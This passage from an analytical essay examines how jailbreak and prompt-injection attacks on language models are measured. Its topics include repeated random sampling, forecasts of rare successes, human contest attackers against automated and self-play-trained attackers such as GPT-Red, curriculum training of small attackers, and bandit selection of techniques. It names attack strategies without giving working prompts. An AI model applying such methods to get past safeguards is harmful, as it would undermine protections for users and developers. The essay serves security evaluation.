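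Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the dangerous sentence, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The negative base-10 logarithm of that chance has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore easily produce no dangerous answers, even though a much larger set would include a query that works quite often.

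Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they could lead a company to release a model it should have fixed.

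They also used the method to choose between two automated attackers, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote better queries but cost at least ten times as much. The forecasts picked the attacker that would find the more dangerous query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the attacker that won more often overall. When the two attackers' best queries differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

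The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the model's refusals. The extrapolations were also at most about a thousandfold, which is small for companies whose models process billions of queries a day.

### What repetition achieves against a defense

Random variation can become almost useless once a developer adds a defense. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested three small open models with 100 harmful requests. With no added defense, trying 100 random variations of each request succeeded for 89%, 92% and 62% of the requests on the three models. With SAGE, a defense that tells the model to judge whether a request is harmful before answering it, the same number of attempts succeeded for 3% of the requests on one model and none on the other two.

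SAGE was less effective against repeated use of a better attack. On one model it stopped 99.8% of attempts, but 12 of the 100 requests succeeded at least once within 100 attempts. A separate filter on the same model stopped only 95.6% of attempts, but ten requests succeeded. If every request had been equally likely to get past that filter on each attempt, about 99 would have succeeded.

The likely reason is that the filter gives the same result each time it checks the same prompt, so most of the attempts that got through probably came from a few requests. With SAGE, the model writes a new judgment each time, so each attempt is another chance for a mistake. A developer who looked only at the share of attempts stopped would have thought SAGE much stronger, although slightly more requests got through it at least once.

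### Whether enough attempts break anything

Hughes and colleagues write that their trends suggest random variation may eventually succeed on any request. A fitted power law can't establish this, because the conclusion is built into the formula. *N*^(−*a*) always approaches zero as *N* grows, and a Beta distribution allows no group of requests to have *p* exactly zero.

A test could easily miss requests that can never break. Suppose they make up 10% of all requests, and the share of the others still unbroken after *N* attempts is *N*^(−0.3). About 33% of all requests then remain unbroken after 100 attempts, and about 21% after 1,000. A power law through those two points predicts 14% at 10,000 attempts, while the true figure is about 16%. That error is smaller than the average error in Hughes and colleagues' forecasts, so it would not stand out. At a million attempts the power law predicts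 6%, but the true figure is over 11% and can never fall below 10%.

In practice, *p* can be exactly zero, because many systems choose each word only from the most likely candidates, which can rule out some answers entirely. Repeating a prompt also achieves nothing if the response never changes. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their own experiment. They had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model set to always choose the most likely word, so they had in effect made only one attempt. They changed the setting, reran the experiment, and recommend that other researchers count how many distinct responses they get.

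The evidence that every request eventually succeeds also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without changing the wording. With one attempt per request, none of their three automated judges found any successes. With 100 attempts per request, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a language model with detailed instructions counted 50%. One researcher who read the answers informally estimated about 42%. Many requests did succeed, but the 100% figure included incoherent answers.

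A judge's mistakes accumulate with more attempts, so even an accurate judge can make a safe model look unsafe. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 of its responses. The judge will count about 10% of requests as broken after 100 attempts per request, 63% after 1,000, and nearly all of them after 10,000.

Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by reading every answer that their judge had flagged. The program stopped working on a request after a flagged answer, so false alarms left some requests with fewer than 10,000 attempts, and the published success rates may be slightly too low. Feng and colleagues used automated judges both for their forecasts and for the results they checked the forecasts against, so the forecasts may be accurate partly because they predict the judges' mistakes.

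All of these success rates also assume that nobody stops the attacker. If a company sometimes closes an account after a harmful request, the attacker may run out of attempts before succeeding. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding and a chance *q* of getting the account closed, and never does both. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is:

*p* / (*p* + *q*)

If *p* is one in 1,000 and *q* is one in 20, this is only about 2%. The attacker would need about 35 accounts for an even chance of success, so the cost of opening accounts could matter more than the cost of computation. Blocking does little against an attack that usually works within a few attempts, and nothing against someone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer.

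## What skilled attackers know and how much they differ

The program in Hughes and colleagues' experiment did not learn from its earlier attempts. People start with different knowledge, and most of them learn as they go. In large contests, a small minority of entrants make most of the successful attacks. Some of them may be more skilled than the rest, while others may just try more often or be lucky, and it is hard to tell which from a list of winners.

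### What there is to be good at

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They looked for people who were especially active in online discussions of jailbreaks. The interviewees included a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems), an artist and someone who did inventory at a marijuana farm. From the interviews, they listed 12 strategies, such as inventing a world with different rules, and 35 more specific techniques.

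Knowledge of existing techniques is probably the easiest part of skill to acquire. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes an experiment with 92 people who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers classed the lower-rated half as novices and the other half as experts, and asked everyone to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for one, which never worked, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. Nearly all the experts borrowed from existing jailbreaks, and they tended to get more detailed answers than the novices, some of whom got only refusals.

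Effort may explain part of that gap, because participants chose how many attempts to make. The novices had the advantage of writing more varied prompts than the experts, possibly because they had seen fewer examples to copy. Some novices came up with a new approach, presenting the request as a way to protect people, and it worked at least once for everyone who tried it.

Familiar strategies may help less when all the competitors know them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week prompt injection contest in which 464 people tried to make AI agents do something harmful and conceal it from the user. The researchers used AI models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. For 24 of the 27, between 3.0% and 4.3% of attempts succeeded, so an entrant would have gained little by switching from a typical strategy to the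 best one. The average attempt combined about four strategies, which makes differences between them harder to see. Still, the narrow range suggests that success depends a lot on how well someone carries out a strategy.

Carrying out an attack involves reading the model's responses and adjusting. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees described making "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Most interviewees spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack and kept no organized record of what they had tried. They also had rules of thumb about when to abandon a conversation and start a new one. It is hard to tell from interviews how much such intuition helps, because the interviewees were people who posted their results online, and people with equally strong hunches that failed would have had less to post. One of the 35 techniques, asking the model to generate its response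 again, takes no intuition.

Knowledge of the harmful subject also helps attackers, partly because they have to recognize when an attack has succeeded. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise in which Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to attack its models. Some asked how to make bombs or drugs, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these workers knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most company employees who do this work have limited knowledge of fields such as law, history and linguistics.

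Subject knowledge can also come from experience. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from groups that are often stereotyped spent up to 45 minutes each trying to draw harmful responses from a model. Of their 82 attempts, 52 (63%) succeeded and 14 were ambiguous. That success rate is high, but the model may have been easy to provoke, and without a comparison group of people from outside those groups, the study doesn't show how much the participants' experience helped.

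Some attackers build tools. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a 2023 contest, HackAPrompt, in which some entrants wrote software to share prompts within a team, test them in bulk and partly automate shortening them. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, made a cruder tool, a template for requesting insults in which they kept changing the target group and the insult's first letter. This took little thought and produced many attempts but hardly any coverage.

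The last part of skill is choosing where to look. Anthropic's crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts, but the company's own staff, testing informally, found successful kinds of attack that none of those attempts had used, such as asking the model to play a malicious character. The crowdworkers also never tried to get harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Their instructions didn't mention code, and Ganguli and colleagues suggest that experts in other fields might have thought of it. In Timm and colleagues' study, by contrast, the expert concentrated on a few effective techniques but mostly succeeded in the same places as random search.

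### What equal skill would look like

Suppose 500 people enter a contest and make ten attempts each, and every attempt has a 1% chance of success. They will have about 50 successes between them, with about 46 people succeeding once and only about two succeeding more than once. If a real contest of this size had a dozen repeat winners, luck would be a poor explanation, and the entrants must have differed in skill or effort.

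The number of repeat winners doesn't show which of the two it was. The table compares three invented contests, each with 5,000 attempts and an average of 50 successes.

| Contest | Who makes the attempts | Chance per attempt | People with more than one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 500 people, 10 each | 1% | 2 |
| Unequal skill | 500 people, 10 each | 10% for 50 people, zero for the rest | 13 |
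| Unequal effort | 50 people, 100 each | 1% | 13 |

A list of winners isn't enough to tell whether entrants differed in skill or in effort. Knowing how many attempts each entrant made helps distinguish the two, because the 50 strongest entrants succeed on 10% of their attempts when skill is unequal, compared with only 1% for the 50 busiest when effort is unequal.

Calculating the winners' success rate from the same round that made them winners can overstate their skill. Even when everyone is equal, the two repeat winners succeed on at least 20% of their ten attempts, purely by luck. A second round that gives everyone the same number of attempts avoids this problem. With ten more attempts each, the 13 repeat winners would have about 13 successes in total if they were more skilled than the rest, and about one if they had only tried more often.

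The second round should also have new targets, because an attacker can reuse a prompt that works. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from their contest and searched them for near-copies. The largest group of near-copies contained 63 attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. That person may be exceptionally skilled, or may have had one very good idea and reused it. The simple test would count 63 wins in either case, even though the attempts were far from independent.

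### What the large exercises show

Three large exercises give some idea of how much attackers differ. The earliest, Anthropic's from 2022, used models far behind today's. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in the spring of 2025 in which people attacked AI agents directly and through hidden instructions. The third is the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

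| Exercise | People | Attempts | Attempts per person | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 | 120 | about 35%, rated by the attackers |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | about 900 | 3.4% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 3.2% |

These averages don't show how widely effort varied. About 50 of Anthropic's crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30.

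Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how effective each person was, separately from how many attempts they made. They fitted a linear mixed model, a statistical method that can separate differences between people from the variation in each person's results. They measured success by another AI model's score for the most harmful response in each conversation. They found that some people were particularly effective and others were not. This is better evidence of unequal skill than a list of winners, especially since Anthropic assigned people to models at random, so nobody could raise their score by choosing an easier model.

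However, people chose their own topics, and some were easier than others. For example, attempts to get help with lying or cheating succeeded relatively often. Knowing which topics are easier is arguably a skill, but a worker could also have picked an easy one by luck. People also disagreed about what counted as a success. Reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 conversations, and when the ratings were reduced to success or failure, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

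The 2026 results are harder to interpret. Dziemian and colleagues write that a small number of "skilled" participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, but their published totals are better evidence of effort than of skill. The 50 people who tried most made about 88% of the attempts, and the 50 who succeeded most had about 88% of the successes. The researchers don't say whether these were the same 50 people. If they were, they succeeded on about 3.2% of their attempts, the same rate as everyone else. If they weren't, the 50 who tried most had less than 88% of the successes, and so a lower success rate than everyone else.

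The shares are approximate, but successes were concentrated among a few people about as much as we would expect if those people had simply tried more. The concentration is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks. People may still have differed in skill, and the 50 may include some with very high success rates and others with very low ones. Those who tried most may also have spent more time on difficult models. Attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, so a person's choice of model could easily matter more than their skill.

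A proper test of skill would compare individuals' success rates on the same model and scenario. It would work best for the most active people. The top 50 averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, so someone with twice the usual success rate would stand out. The other 414 people averaged 79 attempts and 2.5 successes. One of them with five successes might be twice as skilled as average or just lucky, since about 11% of people of average skill would get five or more by chance.

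Most outsiders can't run this test because Dziemian and colleagues gave the full data only to the British and American government institutes. They gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open models. They gave the public the software for running the scenarios and a small set of attacks on one open model.

The 2025 contest ran in four weekly waves, each with new tasks, so it came close to having the second round that the equal-skill test needs. If the people who did best per attempt in one wave also did best in the next, that would be good evidence of skill. The contest's overall totals can't show this, and the prizes complicate the comparison because some of the $171,800 went to people with the most or the fastest successes, which encouraged effort. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest that also paid $200 for the shortest working prompt on each challenge,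 and anyone could take over the prize by finding a shorter one. This rewards people for improving an attack that already works.

Records that leave out failures can't be used for the test. HackAPrompt's organizers kept two sets of prompts, and 7.7% of the 560,161 practice prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 that people submitted for scoring. Anyone who had only the submissions would greatly overestimate how often entrants succeeded. Bug bounty payments also leave out failed attempts. The experiment in *Don't Listen To Me* recorded every prompt and the time it was sent, so its data could be used to compare novices and experts per attempt, though only on one task and a model that is now very old.

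Teams in one ordinary software hacking contest had extremely different results. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that 46,052 teams registered for picoCTF in 2019, a two-week competition with 124 problems. About 60% of the teams solved nothing, while 13 solved everything. Teams equal in skill and effort could not produce these results, however the problems varied in difficulty. If every team had a 60% chance of solving nothing, each would solve at most about half a problem on average, and practically none would solve all 124. But many of the teams that solved nothing may never have started, so some of the difference may be due to effort rather than skill.

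It is also risky to compare people who took part in different exercises. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had the same AI model carry out 22,500 attacks on five open models and changed only its instructions, which they adapted from real exercises, including Anthropic's in 2022 and the 2025 contest. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples of attacks and lower when they defined the harm. Very general and very specific instructions both did better than those in between. The attacker was an AI model, so the effects on people may be different. But if instructions alone can change the same attacker's results, the gap between 35% and 3% in the table is very little evidence of whether crowdworkers in 2022 were better than contest entrants three years later.

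### Whether an expert's advantage lasts

An expert who knows a technique that nobody else knows has an advantage until other people copy it or the AI company blocks it, which can happen quickly. Inie and colleagues' interviewees saw companies shut down attacks from one week to the next, and one was surprised that the original form of prompt injection seemed to have lasted only from early to late 2022. Sharing techniques was normal among the interviewees. Even professionals at one company, who had started with methods from academic research, ended up building their tools from what people were posting on Twitter.

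The prompt injection contest gives a rough measure of how fast attacks go out of date. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 selected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair, because 344 of the attacks had been chosen for having already worked on the older model. But even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the others must have too, so an attacker who kept using the same prompts would have lost more than half of their success rate when the new model came out.

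Inie and colleagues observe that specific techniques go out of date sooner than general strategies, and the contests support this. Writing text that imitates the model's own reasoning was a common strategy in the spring 2025 contest and had the highest success rate of all 27 strategies in the later contest. However, the organizers of the later contest had turned off most models' reasoning, which may have affected how well the strategy worked.

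Skill at attacking easy models may not carry over to hard ones, so a person could build up an impressive record without having found any attack that works on a hard model. The selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model in the contest, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Practically none of the 276 that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easier models, worked on Opus 4.5.

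The skills attackers need have also changed. Fredrikson, the head of Gray Swan, told Kahn that in the firm's first contest, in 2024, attackers broke some open models from Chinese companies within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though usually no more than about a day. The targets are now agents, which take more technical knowledge to attack, so some people who did well in that contest may no longer have an advantage.

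Newcomers may also catch up quickly. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate, even one from a nontechnical field, could become "pretty competent" without years of experience. His company recruits testers from its contests, so he has an interest in encouraging beginners. But if he is right, a company can train competent attackers fairly quickly, and only outstanding ones will be hard to replace.

Identifying the best attackers takes repeated tests. Suppose an expert finds a new technique every two months, and each one works for a month before the company blocks it. The expert is far ahead of everyone else half the time and no better than them the rest of the time, so a contest held on a single weekend could make the expert look either exceptional or ordinary. Dziemian and colleagues hope to hold a contest every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. If the organizers tracked the same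 people across contests and counted their attempts, they could see whether anyone keeps finding new techniques after the old ones stop working.

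## People compared with automated attackers

People differ so much in skill and effort that an automated attacker can beat most of them and still lose to the best few, or to the whole group combined. The result of a comparison therefore depends on which people the researchers count and how much effort they allow each side.

In 2024, people clearly outperformed automated attackers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers to attack versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests. Each person had at most 30 minutes per request and could not see the others' work. On three of the hardened models, the red-teamers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

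The experts beat the automated attacks without trying more often. The 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues collected averaged about five messages each. GCG, one of the six automated attacks, typically tests 512 variations in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in total, according to *The Attacker Moves Second*. But the experts could hold a conversation, while each automated attack had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the experts' successes on the 240 requests took more than one message. The researchers left out the closest automated equivalent, a program that builds up to a request over several turns, because its code wasn't yet public. Their result is good evidence that conversations exposed weaknesses that single messages missed, but it doesn't show how people would have compared with a program that could also converse.

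Extra time seemed to help the experts less when they didn't know the subject. In a separate test, they tried to recover biology knowledge that other researchers had removed from a model. None of them had technical experience in biosecurity, and they spent 240 hours on 43 questions. They again beat the automated attacks, but their success rate was lower than in any other test. The removal may also have made these questions harder.

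### One search against a crowd

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) compared people with an evolutionary search program on the same 29 prompt injection scenarios. In each round, one language model rewrote earlier attacks and a second scored the results from 1 to 10. The program kept a varied set of the best attacks to rewrite in the next round, and could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The people competed in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

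Each of the 29 scenarios was broken by at least one contestant, while the automated search broke 20 (69%). Only three contestants tried all 29. The best of them broke about 22 (75%), only about two more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search's results vary a lot from run to run, so a second run could easily have changed the order.

The crowd's perfect score is weaker evidence of human skill than it looks, because *The Attacker Moves Second* counts a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded. Suppose 100 people each have a 5% chance of breaking any given scenario. Each would break one or two of the 29 scenarios on average, far fewer than the search. But the chance that at least one person breaks a given scenario is 99.4%, so the group would probably break all 29.

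The search ran only once on each scenario, so its nine failures could reflect either bad luck or a limit on its abilities. If it had a 69% chance of breaking each scenario, three independent runs would be expected to break 97% of them. If the nine were beyond its abilities, more runs would not help. In a larger set of tests, the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, so four runs of 200 queries might have done better than one run of 800.

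The researchers also describe people as collectively more efficient, with the best contestant using as few as 50 queries. That figure excludes the other contestants' queries. If 200 people had each made 50, the group would have made 10,000.

Some conditions favored the search. When the defense was a filter, the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. They also chose how long to spend on each scenario, so some may have done badly on one because they gave up early.

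The choice of target model could matter more than any of this. In the larger set of tests, the search attacked two models with the same defense, which marks trusted text so the model pays more attention to it. The search succeeded in 99% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47% with GPT-5 Mini. If a contest had used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, people and the search would have looked equally good.

### People who chose to automate

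In the contest, the researchers built the automated attacker, whereas users of Crucible, a website of AI security puzzles run by the company Dreadnode, decide whether to write a program. In a typical puzzle, the user has to get a model to reveal a secret code. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 of these puzzles. They report a success rate of 69.5% with automation and 47.6% by hand.

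These rates count each pair of one person and one puzzle once, however many attempts the person made. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded. People used automation in 347 of about 6,627 pairs, or 5.2%. The researchers give 5.2% as the share of users who automated and, elsewhere, as the share of attacks that were automated, but it matches neither of those.

Automation's share of attempts was probably much larger. Mulla and colleagues counted 18,944 manual sessions averaging eight attempts each, or about 152,000 attempts. That leaves roughly 63,000 automated attempts, or 29% of the total. (They also report an average of 472.5 attempts for each of the 868 automated sessions, which can't be right, because those sessions alone would contain almost twice as many attempts as the whole dataset.) If the 29% estimate is right, a person who automated a puzzle made about 180 automated attempts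 on it on average, while a person working by hand made about 24. Much of automation's higher success rate could therefore come from making more than seven times as many attempts.

The researchers' method of identifying automation also tied it to effort, because they began by labeling any session with ten or fewer attempts as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated. They then used a classifier and two language models to sort the less obvious cases. Someone who sent three messages and left would count as a manual failure despite hardly trying, which makes manual attackers look less successful. A program that solved a puzzle on its fifth attempt would also count as manual, which makes them look more successful.

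People who automate may also be more skilled. The site supplied example code, but using it still took some programming, and people who take that trouble are probably more determined than average, so they might have solved more puzzles by hand too. Their choice of puzzles doesn't explain the gap. If people working by hand had attempted the same mix of puzzles that others automated, with their usual success rate on each, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly the share they did solve.

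A better test would give a ready-made program to randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else. It would be easier to compare each person's results on puzzles they did and didn't automate, but people may save automation for puzzles they can't solve by hand. This may be why people who used only automation solved 77% of their puzzles, while those who combined it with work by hand solved 63%. Many in the second group may have switched methods after getting stuck.

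People who succeeded by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for those who succeeded with automation. Part of the reason is that people don't need a program for puzzles they can solve in a minute. But working by hand was also faster on one puzzle considered separately, with a median of 3.9 minutes compared with 25.8 for automation. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the clock started at a person's first attempt. If someone failed by hand for 20 minutes and then ran a program that succeeded in five, all 25 minutes counted as automated. Time spent writing a program before the first attempt didn't count.

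Two successes show what each method can be good for. One person solved a puzzle with their 12th message by presenting the request as a game. A program solved another on its 614th attempt, with a small misspelling that few people would have thought to try after hundreds of refusals. Mulla and colleagues suggest having people come up with ideas and programs test the variations. That is plausible, but their own data don't directly support it, because people who combined the two methods had a lower success rate.

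### Training an attacker by practice

The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* kept its best attacks while it worked on a scenario, but the model that wrote them didn't change. In July 2026, OpenAI described an attacker that improves through training. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained it by *self-play*, in which an attacking model and the models defending against it practice against each other.

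In each round, an AI agent (the defender) has an ordinary task, such as searching the web, and GPT-Red can change one thing the agent will read. GPT-Red writes an attack, tests it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. It earns a reward if the final attack works and stays within what a real attacker could plausibly change. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its task. Training adjusts both models, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

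With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow group of attacks, a problem much like the one OpenAI described in 2024. Adding many defenders with different weaknesses helped. After an early version of the attacker trained against nine models, the attacks it wrote for one often failed on the others, which suggests it had learned to adapt to its target.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while people succeeded on 13%. The scenarios came from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, and GPT-Red hadn't trained on them.

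It is unclear what the 13% measures. OpenAI describes both figures as shares of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues describe them as average attack success rates. If they had counted a scenario as broken whenever any contestant succeeded, as in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the human figure might have been far higher. That method favors the crowd, while an average favors the program because it counts a beginner's attack as much as an expert's. The human success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Across all 13 models in the contest, people succeeded on 3.2% of their attempts, but on 12.8% of the attacks they chose to submit for judging.

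One result from Wallace and colleagues suggests that the human figure is easy to match. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when asked to write one attack for each scenario without testing it on the target.

The two sides also differed greatly in effort. Dziemian and colleagues added GPT-5.1 partway through their contest, and it received fewer attempts than any other model. Contestants didn't know which model was which and could switch to an easier one at any time. The prizes came to $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack, not counting the contestants' unpaid time. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, which was then OpenAI's best model. It was trained against a range of the company's own models, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. The tool it uses to test attacks can also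 report how likely the target was to choose each word, which the contestants couldn't see.

A comparison with GPT-5.5 is better evidence that training turns effort into skill, because GPT-Red started as the same model. When both could test their attacks on the target, GPT-Red succeeded more often after the same number of tests. In another experiment, each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stopped making progress while GPT-Red continued, even when both had generated the same amount of text.

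An attacker can improve during a single search. Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained model a fixed number of queries and had it either make independent attempts or see the result of each attempt before making the next. It succeeded more often when it saw the results, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. The random variation tests by Hughes and colleagues therefore probably understate what the same number of attempts can achieve.

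Training an attacker is worth the cost only if a company will use it enough. Suppose training costs $10 million, each success afterward costs $1, and people charge $101 per success. The trained attacker becomes cheaper than people after 100,000 successes. OpenAI may well need that many, since it trains its new models on GPT-Red's attacks. A company that only wants to check one product before release would do better to hire people or rent an attacker someone else has trained.

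GPT-Red can also attack systems outside a test. After practicing on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, it made the real machine cut a price to 50 cents, order an expensive item and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. But the researchers chose the target and the three goals, and they write that people may still find kinds of attack, or whole scenarios, that GPT-Red would miss. It has also had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and images than on prompt injections in text, so the comparison with people may not hold for those.

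Entrants in the spring 2025 contest were already using attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, a class that OpenAI calls new and credits to an early version of GPT-Red. GPT-Red's versions may be more elaborate. Finding a known idea without copying it is still evidence of skill, but it doesn't extend coverage beyond what people had already tried.

GPT-Red's advantage also depends on the target. In a similar test on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time. Attacks saved from the human contest all failed on GPT-5.6, but they were old and written for other models. For a fair comparison, people would need to write new attacks for GPT-5.6. They might now do better than GPT-Red, because the model has been trained so heavily against GPT-Red's style.

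### Whether the attacker must be more capable than its target

In the main comparison, GPT-Red started from a more capable model than the one it attacked. If attackers generally need such an advantage, a company could worry less about attackers with access only to weaker models. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the stronger of the two attackers wrote better queries, which is some evidence that capability helps.

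However, a much smaller model can learn to beat a larger one. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its targets were two open models with 31 billion and 120 billion parameters. For each target, they chose four harmful requests on which an attacker without this training had failed thousands of times.

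Such requests are hard to learn from, because an attacker that always fails gets no signal about which failures were closer to success. The researchers solved this by first training the attacker on a modified version of the target that rarely refused. They then restored the target's refusals in small steps, moving on whenever the attacker succeeded often enough, until the attacker was training on the original model.

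The trained attacker then succeeded on 26% to 61% of individual attempts against the larger target, depending on the request. 3,000 failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.1%, so training probably raised the rate more than 200-fold, and making more attempts would have been a poor substitute. An attacker that practiced only on the original target had no success on seven of the eight requests.

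Luck still mattered. For one request to the smaller target, three training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had success rates between zero and 26%. Someone who ran the training only once could have concluded that the method didn't work.

The gradual method mattered less when the attacker could practice on requests of varying difficulty. Burzyński and colleagues trained other attackers on eight requests at once and tested them on 39 new ones. Against the larger target, the gradual method succeeded on 54% of attempts, compared with 56% for ordinary practice on the original target. The easier requests apparently gave the attacker enough early success to learn from. Success on new requests suggests that the attackers had learned reusable techniques rather than memorizing one prompt for each request.

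The gradual method requires changing the target, so an outsider couldn't use it directly on a closed model. The model's developer could, and anyone could use it on an open model. A small attacker can beat a large target, but in this experiment it had access that most attackers of closed models lack.

The target's general ability is also a poor guide to how hard it is to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on a difficult science test. More capable models were slightly harder to attack (a correlation of −0.31), but the comparison included so few models that this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini 2.5 Pro. How a developer trains a model to resist attacks seems to matter more than how capable the model is.

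To measure the effect of the attacker's capability, researchers would need to test a range of attackers on the same target with the same access, number of attempts, and training. If training differed, a well-trained small model could look more capable than an untrained large one.

### Remembering what worked

An attacker can also gain skill without any change to the underlying model, by keeping a record of what worked. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, gave a program 16 techniques from earlier research and let it make up to ten attempts at each harmful request. It chose which technique to try next with this formula:

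score = *z* + 0.45 × √(log *N* / *n*)

Here *z* is the technique's average result so far in that category of request, *n* is the number of times the program has tried it there, and *N* is the total number of attempts in the category with all techniques. The second term gives a bonus to techniques the program has rarely tried. Suppose results run from 0 to 1 and the program has made 100 attempts in a category. A technique with an average of 0.3 over 50 attempts scores about 0.44. One with an average of 0.1 over four attempts scores about 0.58, so the program tries it first because its poor record may have been bad luck.

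Across eight target models, this method succeeded on 72.0% of requests in one public test set and 68.1% in another, compared with 63.9% and 60.7% for trying the same techniques in random order. It also needed fewer attempts on average, between four and five instead of about six. Both approaches had the same techniques and the same limit on attempts, so the difference comes from choosing what to try first. The comparison therefore isolates one part of skill fairly well, and the program learned that skill from its own earlier attempts.

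The program then studied its failures and wrote new techniques. On the five models where Wen and colleagues tested this, its success rate on the first test set rose 17.5 percentage points, from 56.7% to 74.2%. But the program had only ten attempts per request before the rise and 30 after it. With the same 20 extra attempts, two rival methods, TAP and ReNeLLM, improved by about 12 and 16 points. Most of the 17.5 points could therefore come from the extra attempts rather than the new techniques.

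The evidence is clearer for GPT-5.4, where the new techniques probably did help. The program's success rate on that model rose from 13.9% to 62.5%, while none of the four rival methods gained more than about 16 points. Some of the techniques also worked on models the program hadn't developed them for. Seven of the most successful had an average success rate of 41% on DeepSeek V4 Pro and 26% on GLM 5.2, with one attempt per request. However, the limit of 30 attempts counts only queries to the target, not the computation that another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, used to analyze the failures and write new techniques.

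The program's first 16 techniques came from published research, so it started with a good deal of human skill. Comparing a person who has a good library of techniques with a program that lacks one would mostly measure the value of the library.

### What each comparison held equal

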